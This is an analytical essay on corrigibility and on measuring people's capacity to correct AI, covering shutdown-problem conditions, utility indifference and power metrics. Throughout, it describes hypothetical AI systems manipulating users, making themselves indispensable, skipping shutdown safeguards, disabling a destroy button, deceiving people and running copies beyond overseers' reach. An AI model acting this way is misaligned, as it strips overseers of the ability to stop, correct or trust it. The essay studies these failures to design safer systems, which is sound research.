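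Christiano's argument is informal, and he acknowledges its limits. A large enough error could put the agent outside the ravine. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is also fragile, since a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2015 paper with Soares, worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people and behave in unforeseen ways once it is more capable. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons instead of being a principle it might reconsider. He grants, though, that if an agent learns corrigibility from training, any unreliability in the learning also affects its corrigibility.

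### A chatbot that would rather keep talking

Carey and Everitt (2023) formalize part of this idea in *Human Control*. In their shutdown problem, an AI system acts, a human either requests shutdown or does not, the AI acts again, and the system then either shuts down or continues. $H=0$ means the human requests shutdown, and $S=0$ means the system actually shuts down, including any other agents the AI has created. $U$ is the value of the outcome to the human.

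Their running example is a very capable chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. A user either values the conversation ($L=1$) or does not ($L=0$), with equal probability. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate her ($M=1$) or leave her alone ($M=0$). If it leaves her alone, she asks it to continue when she values the conversation and to stop when she doesn't. Manipulation reverses her request, so that $H = M \oplus L$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The chatbot then stops or carries on, for example by opening a new chat window after she has closed the old one. The value to her is

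$$U = S(2L-1),$$

which is $1$ for a conversation she values, $-1$ for one she doesn't, and $0$ if the chatbot stops.

| What the chatbot does | Value if $L=1$ | Value if $L=0$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always continues | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates her and obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulates her and does the opposite of what she asks | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

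Carey and Everitt discuss the first and last of these behaviours, and the other two follow from the same equations. The chatbot that manipulates and obeys produces the worst result, because the user asks for the wrong thing. The chatbot that manipulates and disobeys does as much good as the honest one. It works out what she values and acts on that, so she benefits as long as it is right about her. But she has no control over it, since asking it to stop makes it continue.

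### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Three conditions together rule out a harmful result. Let $i$ be everything the human knows when she decides whether to request shutdown, and let $U_{S=0}$ be the value she would get if the system shut down.

**Obedience** means that the system shuts down whenever it receives the request:

$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ sets the request to "stop" whether or not the human would have made it, so obedience covers even requests that never occur in practice. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version that covers only requests people actually make.

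**Vigilance** means that the human requests shutdown whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. For every $i$ that can occur,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

A vigilant human may also request shutdown when it isn't needed. Someone who always said "stop" would count as vigilant but would get no use out of the system.

**Caution** means that shutting the system down is acceptable on average:

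$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

Zero is a neutral level, which we can place wherever the minimum acceptable result lies.

The proof that these conditions guarantee $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge 0$ is short. Let $A$ contain the situations $i$ in which continuing is worse than stopping. In each of these, vigilance ensures that the human requests shutdown, and obedience ensures that the system shuts down, so the result is simply the value of stopping. In every situation outside $A$, continuing is at least as good as stopping, because that is how we defined $A$. Weighting each situation by its probability gives

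$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \sum_{i\in A}P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid i] + \sum_{i\notin A}P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid i] \;\ge\; \sum_{i}P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid i] = \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0,$$

where the last step is caution.

The proof assumes that overseers are vigilant with probability 1, which no real overseer achieves. Suppose one run in ten needs a stop, the overseers miss one needed stop in twenty, and each miss costs €2 million more than stopping would have. Lapses then cost an average of €10,000 per run, and the guarantee holds only if stopping is worth at least €10,000 above the neutral level.

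### Switch, monitor and fallback

The same three requirements apply to the car in the first section. Obedience requires the brakes to engage when the monitor commands them to. Vigilance requires the monitor to give that command early enough. Caution requires the car to stop somewhere acceptable, since stopping on a railway crossing could be fatal even if the first two requirements were met.

The conditions also match the overseers' capacity to correct. To be vigilant, administrators need to observe the database agent and understand what they see. The agent must be obedient for their shutdown command to work. Whether stopping is acceptable depends largely on how much they can undo, because an interrupted migration does a great deal of harm unless they can restore the old database.

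The match is imperfect on timing. Suppose a driver first asks for the brakes 39 metres from the wall, one metre too late. Braking is still better than not braking, so she satisfies vigilance as Carey and Everitt define it. Under their definitions, her lateness is a failure of caution, because stopping no longer leads to an acceptable result. To require that she act in time, we have to impose the conditions at every moment. Carey and Everitt suggest doing this by treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem, in which everything the AI has done so far counts as its first action. The moments at which stopping would still be acceptable then correspond to the recoverable set.

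Caution is also weaker than what a control engineer would require, because it constrains only an average. Suppose stopping an agent has a 99% chance of leaving a company €20,000 better off and a 1% chance of leaving it €1 million worse off. The average is a gain of €9,800, so the agent counts as cautious. An engineer would still say that one state in a hundred lies outside the recoverable set. Requiring $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid i]\ge 0$ in every situation would remove most of this difference, and the proof would then guarantee an acceptable expected result in each situation.

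An AI agent can distract the person supervising it, whereas a car's controller can't distract its monitor. Carey and Everitt therefore require the agent to ensure vigilance, which means behaving so that this particular human will ask for shutdown when she should. They call the resulting property joint, meaning that an agent has it only relative to a particular human and interaction. An agent might have it when an experienced engineer supervises it during the day but lack it on the night shift. The recoverable set similarly depends on a specific fallback.

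But these conditions are hard to apply directly, because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Developers who could write that function down could tell the agent to maximise it, and would then have much less need to correct the agent. The list of errors and acceptable repairs in the previous section avoids part of this problem. Carey and Everitt instead suggest methods that might come close to meeting the conditions without full knowledge of human values. Developers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, or use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to detect lies. For caution, they could penalise side effects, using methods such as attainable utility preservation.

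### The indispensable agent

The caution condition closes a loophole left by obedience and vigilance. Suppose the database agent converts the company's billing to a format that only it can process, then starts making mistakes that lose the company €5,000 a week. If the staff shut it down, the company cannot send bills and loses €20,000 a week. A vigilant manager would therefore leave it running. The agent would obey if she told it to stop, but she never does, so it meets the conditions of obedience and vigilance while the losses continue.

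The agent fails the test of caution because shutting it down would put the company €20,000 below the neutral level. To pass, it would have had to keep the old format working or leave the staff a way to send bills themselves. It would have had to do this before anyone wanted to stop it, because no good option was left by the time the mistakes appeared.

How well this works depends on where the company sets the neutral level. If the company uses its position before it bought the agent, the agent has to preserve a way back to that position. If the company moves the level every year to reflect what is realistic, the standard will loosen as the company becomes more dependent on the agent. After ten years, nobody may remember how to send bills by hand. Losing €20,000 a week may then look like the normal cost of turning off an essential system, and the agent would pass the test without having changed.

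Even a fixed neutral level allows a good deal of dependence on the agent. An agent that has already saved the company €100,000 could make its own removal cost €80,000 and still be cautious, because the company would come out €20,000 ahead. This is a problem if the company might want to remove the agent for reasons that do not appear in the accounts.

### The manipulation that remains

An agent that is cautious and ensures vigilance cannot use threats, lies or silence to escape a shutdown that the human ought to request. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it can still manipulate people's moods, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it also does enough good that letting it continue is still better than stopping it. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A cautious agent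 that ensures vigilance could even do so by manipulating someone into being vigilant.

The conditions set by Soares and colleagues exclude all of this, because they forbid any attempt to manipulate. But attempts are harder to check for, since testing what an agent intends would require a definition of intent and probably some access to the agent's internal workings. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern only behaviour and its consequences, so they are easier to test, but they allow some manipulation.

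The recoverable set handles the extra computing power better. If that power lets the agent run more copies than the overseers can find and stop, the next state is unrecoverable, however many lives the cure saves. Changed preferences are harder to handle. Suppose an agent gradually persuades the administrators that merging records aggressively is good practice. They can still observe, understand, undo and stop everything it does, but they no longer regard the wrong merges as errors. If they write the list of errors themselves, they will take those merges off it, and the state will count as recoverable. Writing the list before the agent starts work, or giving part of the job to people it never talks to, would help somewhat.

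### Why a reversible world is not enough

The side-effect penalties in the first section are meant to keep the world reversible, which is one way to make stopping acceptable. Turner proves a result about when this helps. He measures regret as the share of attainable value that an agent loses, from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for the worst. If the designers cannot rule out either an objective or its exact opposite, an agent whose regret is $r$ under one has a regret of $1-r$ under the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 1/2 if it never learns which objective is right. For example, if there are two rooms and each of two possible objectives rewards time spent in a different one, the agent can do no better than alternate between them.

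Now suppose that after $t$ steps a supervisor can replace the agent's behaviour with the best behaviour for the true objective. If the agent is then certain to be able to get back to its starting state within $k$ steps, its worst-case regret is at most

$$1-\gamma^{t+k},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, $k=5$ and a correction after 10 steps, the bound is about 0.14. If the correction comes after 64 steps, the bound is about 0.5. If it never comes, $t$ grows without limit and the bound approaches 1, which guarantees nothing, even though the agent could return to its starting state at any time.

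So reversibility limits the damage only when somebody is able to correct the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) has a related result about the world alone. If an agent can get from one state to another and back within a few steps, the best score it could achieve on any objective is nearly the same from both. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five steps each way, the difference is at most 4.9% of the maximum possible score. This shows that the agent could serve a corrected objective, but not that anyone can give it one. If two companies have identical databases, backups and agents, but only one knows the password that lets staff change the agent's instructions, then only that company has Turner's guarantee, even though a criterion based on the databases and backups alone would rate both companies the same.

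The power to correct is not enough either. Turner gives an example in which the agent's first move puts it irreversibly in one of two states, where some possible objectives favour one state and some favour the other. Even a perfect correction immediately after that move comes too late, and the worst-case regret is 1. The fatal overdose in the previous section was another such case.

Both of Turner's assumptions are demanding. He calls it optimistic to assume that a supervisor can replace the agent's behaviour with any other, since the agent may avoid correction or move beyond the supervisor's reach. A company also can't normally return to its starting state, because its customers keep placing orders whatever the agent does. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that simpler methods address side effects when the agent is the only source of change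 and its task requires nothing irreversible, but that other cases need a more general criterion.

### Willing to be corrected, or possible to correct

An AI system's disposition to accept correction and people's capacity to correct it can each exist without the other.

Utility indifference, a design that Soares and colleagues analyse, produces an agent that accepts shutdown but may leave people unable to stop what it has started. The agent has a utility function $U_N$ for its normal task and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down when somebody presses the button. After an action $a$, the designers add a compensating amount to the shutdown case:

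$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any of that total to make a press more or less likely. If somebody presses the button, the agent acts to shut down.

Suppose this agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and it would need an extra minute of programming to make the machines halt when the button is pressed. Spending that minute would slightly reduce $U_N$. Machines that ignore the button would make a shutdown go much worse according to $U_S$, but the compensation rises to cancel that loss exactly, so the agent skips the extra work. When somebody later presses the button, the agent shuts down as promised, but the machines keep digging. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't accept even the smallest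 loss of $U_N$ to keep its successors and subsystems under control.

People can also lose the ability to correct an AI that has done nothing wrong. An agent may be willing to stop and to explain itself on request, but nobody at the company can correct it if the only administrator with the password has left.

The reverse case, a system that people can correct even though it has no disposition to accept correction, was normal in 2015. Soares and colleagues observed then that programmers who found a bug could simply stop the system and modify it however they liked. A program that sorts invoices has no disposition to accept or resist correction, and people can correct it because it cannot stop them. A more capable agent with every incentive to resist shutdown could be correctable for the same reason if it ran on an isolated machine with a guard beside the plug. Soares and colleagues think it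 unwise to build such an agent, because a system more intelligent than its makers might find a way around restrictions that looked solid to them.

A system is in the recoverable set only if people could correct it now, regardless of why they could. Overseers can partly check this from outside, for example by revoking the agent's access for an hour or restoring a backup. They can't check the agent's disposition in the same way, because it includes what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen. But the definition also requires the next state to be recoverable, and the one after that. If an agent is capable enough to remove its overseers' powers, whether it leaves them in place depends largely on its disposition. Corrigibility can therefore keep a system inside the recoverable set, as physical restrictions can for a weak system.

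### Whether people should keep this capacity

Leading AI developers agree that people should be able to correct today's systems. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, states that Claude models should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. This is because training is imperfect and may produce a model that has overtly or subtly harmful values, knows too little about itself or its situation, or lacks the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. A model with subtly harmful values might not notice them, so it can't be the only judge of whether it needs correcting. The wording leaves open what should happen in a later phase.

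OpenAI puts more weight on what people ask for. Its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour, has been based since October 2026 on faithfulness to human intent. Under it, models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. Human agency is another of the Spec's five values. OpenAI gave its models more room for judgment because it expects more capable models to meet more situations that their instructions do not cover.

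Some people think it is safer to train models only to obey. In *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter reports a worry that Anthropic gives its models long-term goals. A model that cares about the greater good could conclude that the greater good requires subverting human oversight, while a model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to subvert it. This worry applies to any model with aims beyond its instructions. The commenter contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, but the contrast is weaker now that OpenAI also asks its models to use judgment.

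In November 2026, a public dispute began over whether people should eventually hand some decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases think it should. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people ought to prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, though he also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

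Critics told Axios that this is a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

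Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that autocracy might also be more efficient than democracy, but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused rival executives of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what their companies build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Castro suggests that the two sides may be closer in practice than they sound, and their stated positions support her.

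The recoverable set suggests a slightly different distinction from Amodei's, though his is useful. People can hand over a task completely and still be able to take it back. A city could let AI drive every bus and keep the power to recall the fleet, provided it also kept some trained drivers. People's ability to notice later that a decision is going badly and reverse it matters more here than whether the decision counts as governing. An AI that only completed tasks could take that ability away, as the billing agent did.

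The case for giving up the power to intervene is strongest where people use it badly. Suppose an AI system makes one fatal error per thousand treatment decisions, and doctors catch that error but kill two other patients per thousand by wrongly overruling the system. Fewer patients would die if the doctors never intervened. This is a good reason to restrict when doctors may overrule the system, but a weaker reason to make overruling it impossible, because the hospital knows these figures only from records that people can check, and the next version of the system may have a different error rate.

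People may also change their minds about what they want. Carey and Everitt examine this with a property called non-obstruction, which means that people do at least as well as they would by shutting the system down, even after their values change. They prove that an agent has this property, across all changes that leave the human vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she asks lacks this property. It serves her well at first, but if she comes to care only about being obeyed, its value to her falls from an average of 1/2 to −1. A superintelligent AI that made excellent decisions by the standards of 2026 could fail later generations in the same way.

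People can lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run the world will be too complicated. Governments and companies might keep the full legal power to stop those systems, but they would no longer know when to use it.

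## Can the capacity to correct be expressed as a single quantity?

Under the definition of a recoverable set, overseers either can or can't put things right from a given state. The car's monitor had more information, because $h$ gave the number of metres left before the boundary. With a similar number for human oversight, a company could see that its administrators were losing control of an agent while they could still intervene. Researchers have proposed several such numbers. Some count the ways people could change an AI system, and others count the goals people could reach in general.

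### Counting the ways to change an AI

Turner's proposal, which he calls policy-modification corrigibility, uses mutual information. This is the amount that knowing one uncertain quantity tells us about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $H(X)$ is our uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once we know $Y$. If $X$ has $k$ equally likely values, $H(X) = \log_2 k$, so two values give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

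Turner applies this to policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let $\pi^H_t$ be the human's policy now and $\pi^{AI}_n$ the AI's policy at a later time $n$. The measure is

$$\max_{p}\; I(\pi^H_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t, \pi^{AI}_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $p$ ranges over all probability distributions on the policies that the human is able to think of. Because of the maximum, the measure depends on what she could do and ignores what she is likely to do. Turner adapted it from empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, which relates an agent's actions to the later state of the world in the same way.

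Suppose the database agent has a terminal where an administrator must choose one of four new policies, and the agent adopts whichever she picks. If she is equally likely to pick each, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about her choice, and observing the agent's later policy removes all of it. The mutual information is therefore 2 bits, and no other distribution over her choices gives more. If the agent has disabled the terminal, its later policy is the same whatever she does, so the measure is 0. If the terminal accepts only one yes-or-no answer per turn, the measure is 1 bit after one turn and 2 bits after two. It doesn't increase after that because two answers are enough to specify any of the four policies.

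Unreliable terminals get intermediate scores. If this terminal installs a wrong policy one time in ten, with each wrong policy equally likely, its score falls to about 1.37 bits. The score also depends on who uses the terminal, since a more capable person can think of more ways to change the agent.

Nobody knows how much information real people convey through their feedback to an AI. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a channel with two stages, forming a judgement and then expressing it, each with limited capacity. It proves bounds on how well an AI can learn from this feedback, but leaves measuring the channel's capacity to future work.

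### Persuasion and manipulation

Turner illustrates the measure with a room whose walls start out blue. A human and an AI each try to decide whether the walls will be blue or red, and the human can also use a terminal to give the AI any policy she likes. The measure is lowest if the AI immediately switches off the terminal or forces a colour regardless of what she does.

Manipulation lowers the measure by degrees. In the example, a manipulative act has some chance of setting the colour regardless of what the human does, and of cancelling any change she tries to make to the AI. If the database agent similarly kept its old policy half the time at the four-policy terminal, whatever the administrator picked, the measure would fall from 2 bits to 1.

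Persuasion does not lower the measure. It overcomes a casual attempt to paint the room, but a human determined to have a certain colour still gets it. Turner distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the outcome still depends on what the person wants. A shopper who is given relevant facts without filtering will buy red shoes if she likes red and blue shoes if she likes blue. If she would buy red shoes whatever she liked, somebody has manipulated her.

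This is a good test, but it is hard to apply outside the example, where the programmer decided in advance which acts the human could resist. With real people, someone has to judge whether they could have resisted. The measure is also lenient because its formula takes a maximum. In the earlier example, the agent gradually persuaded the administrators that merging records aggressively is good practice. If they could still change the agent's policy by choosing to, the measure stays at its full value, even though none of them ever will. The recoverable set is stricter because it depends on what the people in place would actually do.

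### What the bits leave out

Turner acknowledges the measure's faults, including that it ignores what the human loses in making a correction. In his extreme example, an AI kills someone just before changing its policy as the human had asked, and still gets a high score because the correction went through.

The measure also doesn't require the AI to do what anyone asks. A terminal that always installs the opposite of the chosen policy transmits as much information as one that installs the chosen policy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that relabelling the signals leaves the mutual information unchanged but can reduce the success rate of whoever has to decode them to zero.

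The formula also does not distinguish important changes from trivial ones. A terminal that only lets staff choose among a thousand greetings scores almost 10 bits, while an off switch scores 1, though most companies would rather have the off switch. Restoring deleted records adds nothing to the score, because the formula concerns only the AI's policy.

Turner also thinks the measure is hard to estimate and unsafe as a target for a capable AI. An agent trained to maximize it could raise its score by adding more greetings.

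### The queen and her servants

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants developers to train AI systems for corrigibility and nothing else. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe a system whose overriding objective is to empower its principal, the person it works for, to understand, guide, modify and control it. Harms had earlier tried to define this mathematically. In his formula, a person has power if the world responds to her actions in ways that suit her values:

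$$\text{power}(x) = \mathbb{E}[v(d)] - \mathbb{E}[v(d')].$$

The environment $x$ includes the AI. The formula draws two sets of values, $v$ and $v'$, independently from a fixed distribution $Q$ that favours simple values. Both expectations score an outcome by $v$, but they differ in how the outcome comes about:

- In the gain term, $\mathbb{E}[v(d)]$, the person's real values are $v'$ but she acts as someone with values $v$ would. The outcome is $d$.
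- In the baseline term, $\mathbb{E}[v(d')]$, her real values are $v'$ and she acts on them. The outcome is $d'$.

Harms uses the example of a queen named Alice to explain the odd-looking mismatch in the gain term. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. The gain term is then 44.5. The baseline is the average value of the three foods, 13.3, because a random person is equally likely to order any of them. Her power is the difference, about 31. If her servants always brought what she ordered, it would be about 57.

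Now suppose the servants read her body language and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders. She eats better than before, but her orders have no effect. Because the formula separates her actions from her real values, the two terms are equal and her power is 0.

Scoring an AI only on people's power would not stop it from brainwashing them if that made them more powerful. Harms therefore multiplied the increase in power, compared with the AI doing nothing, by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the AI changes what people value. The AI scores high only if it increases people's power and largely preserves their values. He acknowledged that this factor was too strict, since it would discourage an AI even from talking to someone about the history of philosophy.

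The weighting of time caused another problem. When Harms gave every moment equal weight, an agent might refuse an order to shut down, because obeying would deprive the person who gave it of a powerful servant later.

### A high score for ruining the world

Harms warned from the start that the formula was certainly wrong in some way. About a year later, he reported a flaw much worse than the ones he had listed.

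Suppose a person's actions reveal the values behind them, and the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. We can then describe its behaviour by a function $f(\text{real values}, \text{revealed values})$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\big].$$

In the baseline term, the real and revealed values are always the same. The AI can therefore lower the baseline and raise its score by making the world terrible whenever the two match. In the gain term they usually differ, so the AI can still do exactly what the person's actions indicate. When $v$ and $v'$ happen to be equal, the two terms cancel, so ruining the world in that case does not lower the AI's score.

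To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose there are three dishes, and each person values her favourite at 100, the other two at 0, and spoiled food at −100. Each dish is equally likely to be a person's favourite. An obedient agent serves whatever a person orders. A ruinous agent serves spoiled food if she orders her real favourite, and otherwise serves what she ordered.

| Agent | Gain term | Baseline term | Power | Gain term only | Power with revised baseline |
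|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 100 | 33 | 67 | 100 | 67 |
| Ruinous | 33 | −100 | 133 | 33 | 44 |

The ruinous agent scores twice as high as the obedient one. Real people mostly order what they want, so the agent serves nearly all of them spoiled food. It serves the good dinners that raise its score almost entirely in imaginary cases. Harms expects that an AI following this formula could make itself incorrigible and then turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

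The last two columns of the table apply his attempted repairs to the same example. The simpler repair drops the baseline and keeps only the gain term. The obedient agent then wins, but unclear instructions become dangerous. If gathering power would help the AI serve most sets of values, it might start doing so whenever a person's wishes were ambiguous, and continue until she clarified them.

The other repair draws a third set of values, $v^*$, so that real and revealed values usually differ in the baseline as well:

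$$\text{power}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v',v))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v^*,v'))\big].$$

The AI can no longer tell which term it is in, so the obedient agent again scores highest. But because of the minus sign, the AI still does best on each order by choosing the outcome whose value to the person ordering most exceeds its average value under $Q$. If she likes two dishes equally, the agent will serve the one that other people would like less on average. Harms was not satisfied with either repair, so he discarded the formula and kept it only as a cautionary example.

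As far as he knows, none of the researchers who had read his work noticed the flaw, although few had checked the mathematics closely. He found it himself while working on a toy problem. Meanwhile, Potham and Harms had cited his earlier work and proposed designing a formal metric of corrigibility to use as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to behave in ways that score highly. If a developer had used the formula as the reward for a sufficiently capable agent, the training would have favoured ruin over obedience.

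### Counting the goals people could reach

Another approach counts the goals a person could reach with the AI around. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) develops such a measure, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a version of it from axioms. The AI needs a model of how the world works and of how people would act if they had a given goal, including their habits and mistakes, but it does not try to guess what anyone wants.

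For each goal $g$, which is any set of states a person might want to bring about, the robot calculates $C^g$, the probability that she would reach it, discounted for delay. Her power in bits is then

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g (C^g)^2.$$

Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with mutual information. Squaring the probability of reaching each goal gives extra weight to reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while one who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

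In the 2026 version, much of the formula follows from seven axioms. One requires that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, and another that a person's power over two unrelated situations is the sum of her power over each. Together, the seven axioms imply the logarithm and an exponent above 1. A separate argument about symmetry supports an exponent of 2.

This measure avoids one fault in Turner's. Suppose the four buttons on the agent's terminal lose their labels. Each button still installs a different policy, so Turner's measure stays at 2 bits. But the administrator can now only press one at random, which gives her a one-in-four chance of getting the policy she wants. Ignoring delay, her power is $\log_2(4 \times 1/16) = -2$ bits. A robot trying to increase her power would therefore label the buttons.

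The AI system would not keep adding buttons, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. If a person is 20 times as likely to press the button she wants as any particular wrong one, the best number of buttons is about 19.

### Adding up different people's power

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people with

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with least power. They then combine $P$ across time and across possible futures, again giving more weight to the worst cases.

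In the 2025 version, $\xi = 1$. If two people have 1 bit each, meaning one free choice between two options, no increase in one person's power can justify the robot taking away the other's choice. This protection can fail with three people. At 1 bit each, the sum in the formula is 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's only choice and raises the other two to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. According to a result in the 2026 paper, ruling out such a trade when $k$ others benefit requires $\xi$ to be at least $\log_2(k+1)$, which is about 20 for a million others.

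The measure does not protect people it leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over a grid of squares shared with a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, in 27% to 96% of the layouts. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, so cramped layouts were not the only cause. An agent that maximised the administrators' power over the database could similarly reduce the customers' power over their own records.

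### What a power-maximising robot does

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 measure in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated human from her goal. The robot did not know the goal, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one small world with one simulated person. Heitzig and Potham say tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments are still badly needed.

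They also worked out on paper what the robot would do in several simple situations. When a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation before acting. It asks twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version, because the two versions discount delay slightly differently. It also makes binding promises about how it will react to commands, so people can plan accordingly.

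Some results are less welcome. The robot usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy the robot, because people would then permanently lose its help. In one 2026 calculation, where a person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it on fewer than about one in eleven occasions.

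The robot may also deceive people. In one example, two people do best overall if both give way. When they have correct beliefs about each other, one is certain to reach her goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each believe that the other will not give way, they both give way, and each has a three-in-four chance. The more equal result gets the better score, so the robot deceives them both.

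Heitzig and Potham think it unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot does these things only when they increase total human power. It is clearly undesirable for a measure of the capacity to correct, because the robot has taken away the overseers' ability to shut it down, or given them false beliefs, and offset the loss with other kinds of help. The billing agent in the previous section made itself indispensable in much the same way. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down or turn against people at any time, which would give it a reason to keep them from depending on it. This might help a good deal, but how much would depend on the probability of failure the designers chose.

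### A minimum or a target

Runtime assurance sets a minimum for $h$. The monitor keeps $h$ from falling below zero but does not otherwise restrict where the car goes. A car that maximized $h$ would stay as far from the wall as possible and never take passengers to their destinations.

Requiring a minimum is also safer than maximising when the measure contains mistakes. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, and the measure is accurate for all but one, which it overrates enormously. An agent that maximises the measure will always choose that plan. If the agent instead chooses the best plan for its task from those above the minimum, it will choose the overrated plan about one time in a thousand, provided the mistake is unrelated to the task.

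That condition may well fail. Shorter logs save storage and fewer confirmations save time, so plans that weaken oversight can also be the best ones for the task. An agent that searches hard enough will then find the plans that the measure wrongly allows, just as a planner that keeps retrying finds the errors in its monitor. The measure still has these errors when it is used as a minimum requirement, although the agent no longer has a direct reason to exploit them. For example, if we required a score of at least 60 on Harms's original formula, the obedient agent would pass with 67 and the ruinous one with 133.

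Heitzig and Potham discuss both uses. Used as a minimum, their measure would permit an action only if the expected long-term score were at least as good as it would be if human power stayed at today's level forever. The robot could then pursue some other objective within that limit. They point out that forbidding any decrease in power might rule out every action. This could easily happen with the database agent, for instance if an administrator resigns and nothing the agent does can make up for her absence. The designers would have to specify in advance what the agent should do in that case.

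For most of their analysis, they instead use soft maximisation, in which the robot chooses higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. They do this partly because their measures will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. Soft maximisation makes the robot less likely to exploit a measure's mistakes, but requiring a minimum seems better for the capacity to correct. Once a company's administrators can reliably stop an agent, the company gains little from giving them more ways to do so, and it bought the agent to do other work.

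### Four capacities in one number

None of these measures was designed to combine observing, understanding, undoing and shutting down. Scoring each ability from 0 to 1 and taking the average can hide the complete lack of one of them. Suppose one company's administrators can observe, understand and undo everything their agent does but have no way to stop it. Their average is 0.75, which is higher than that of a company that scores 0.7 on all four, even though the first company's agent can repeat any damage faster than the staff can repair it.

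Multiplying the scores gives the first company 0 and the second 0.24. This is right for errors that take all four capacities to correct, but many errors take fewer. If the agent sends one wrong email and finishes its work, nobody needs to stop it. If it starts deleting files, the staff can stop it first and find out why later. An average therefore overstates the capacity to correct, a product sometimes understates it, and no fixed set of weights can be right for every error.

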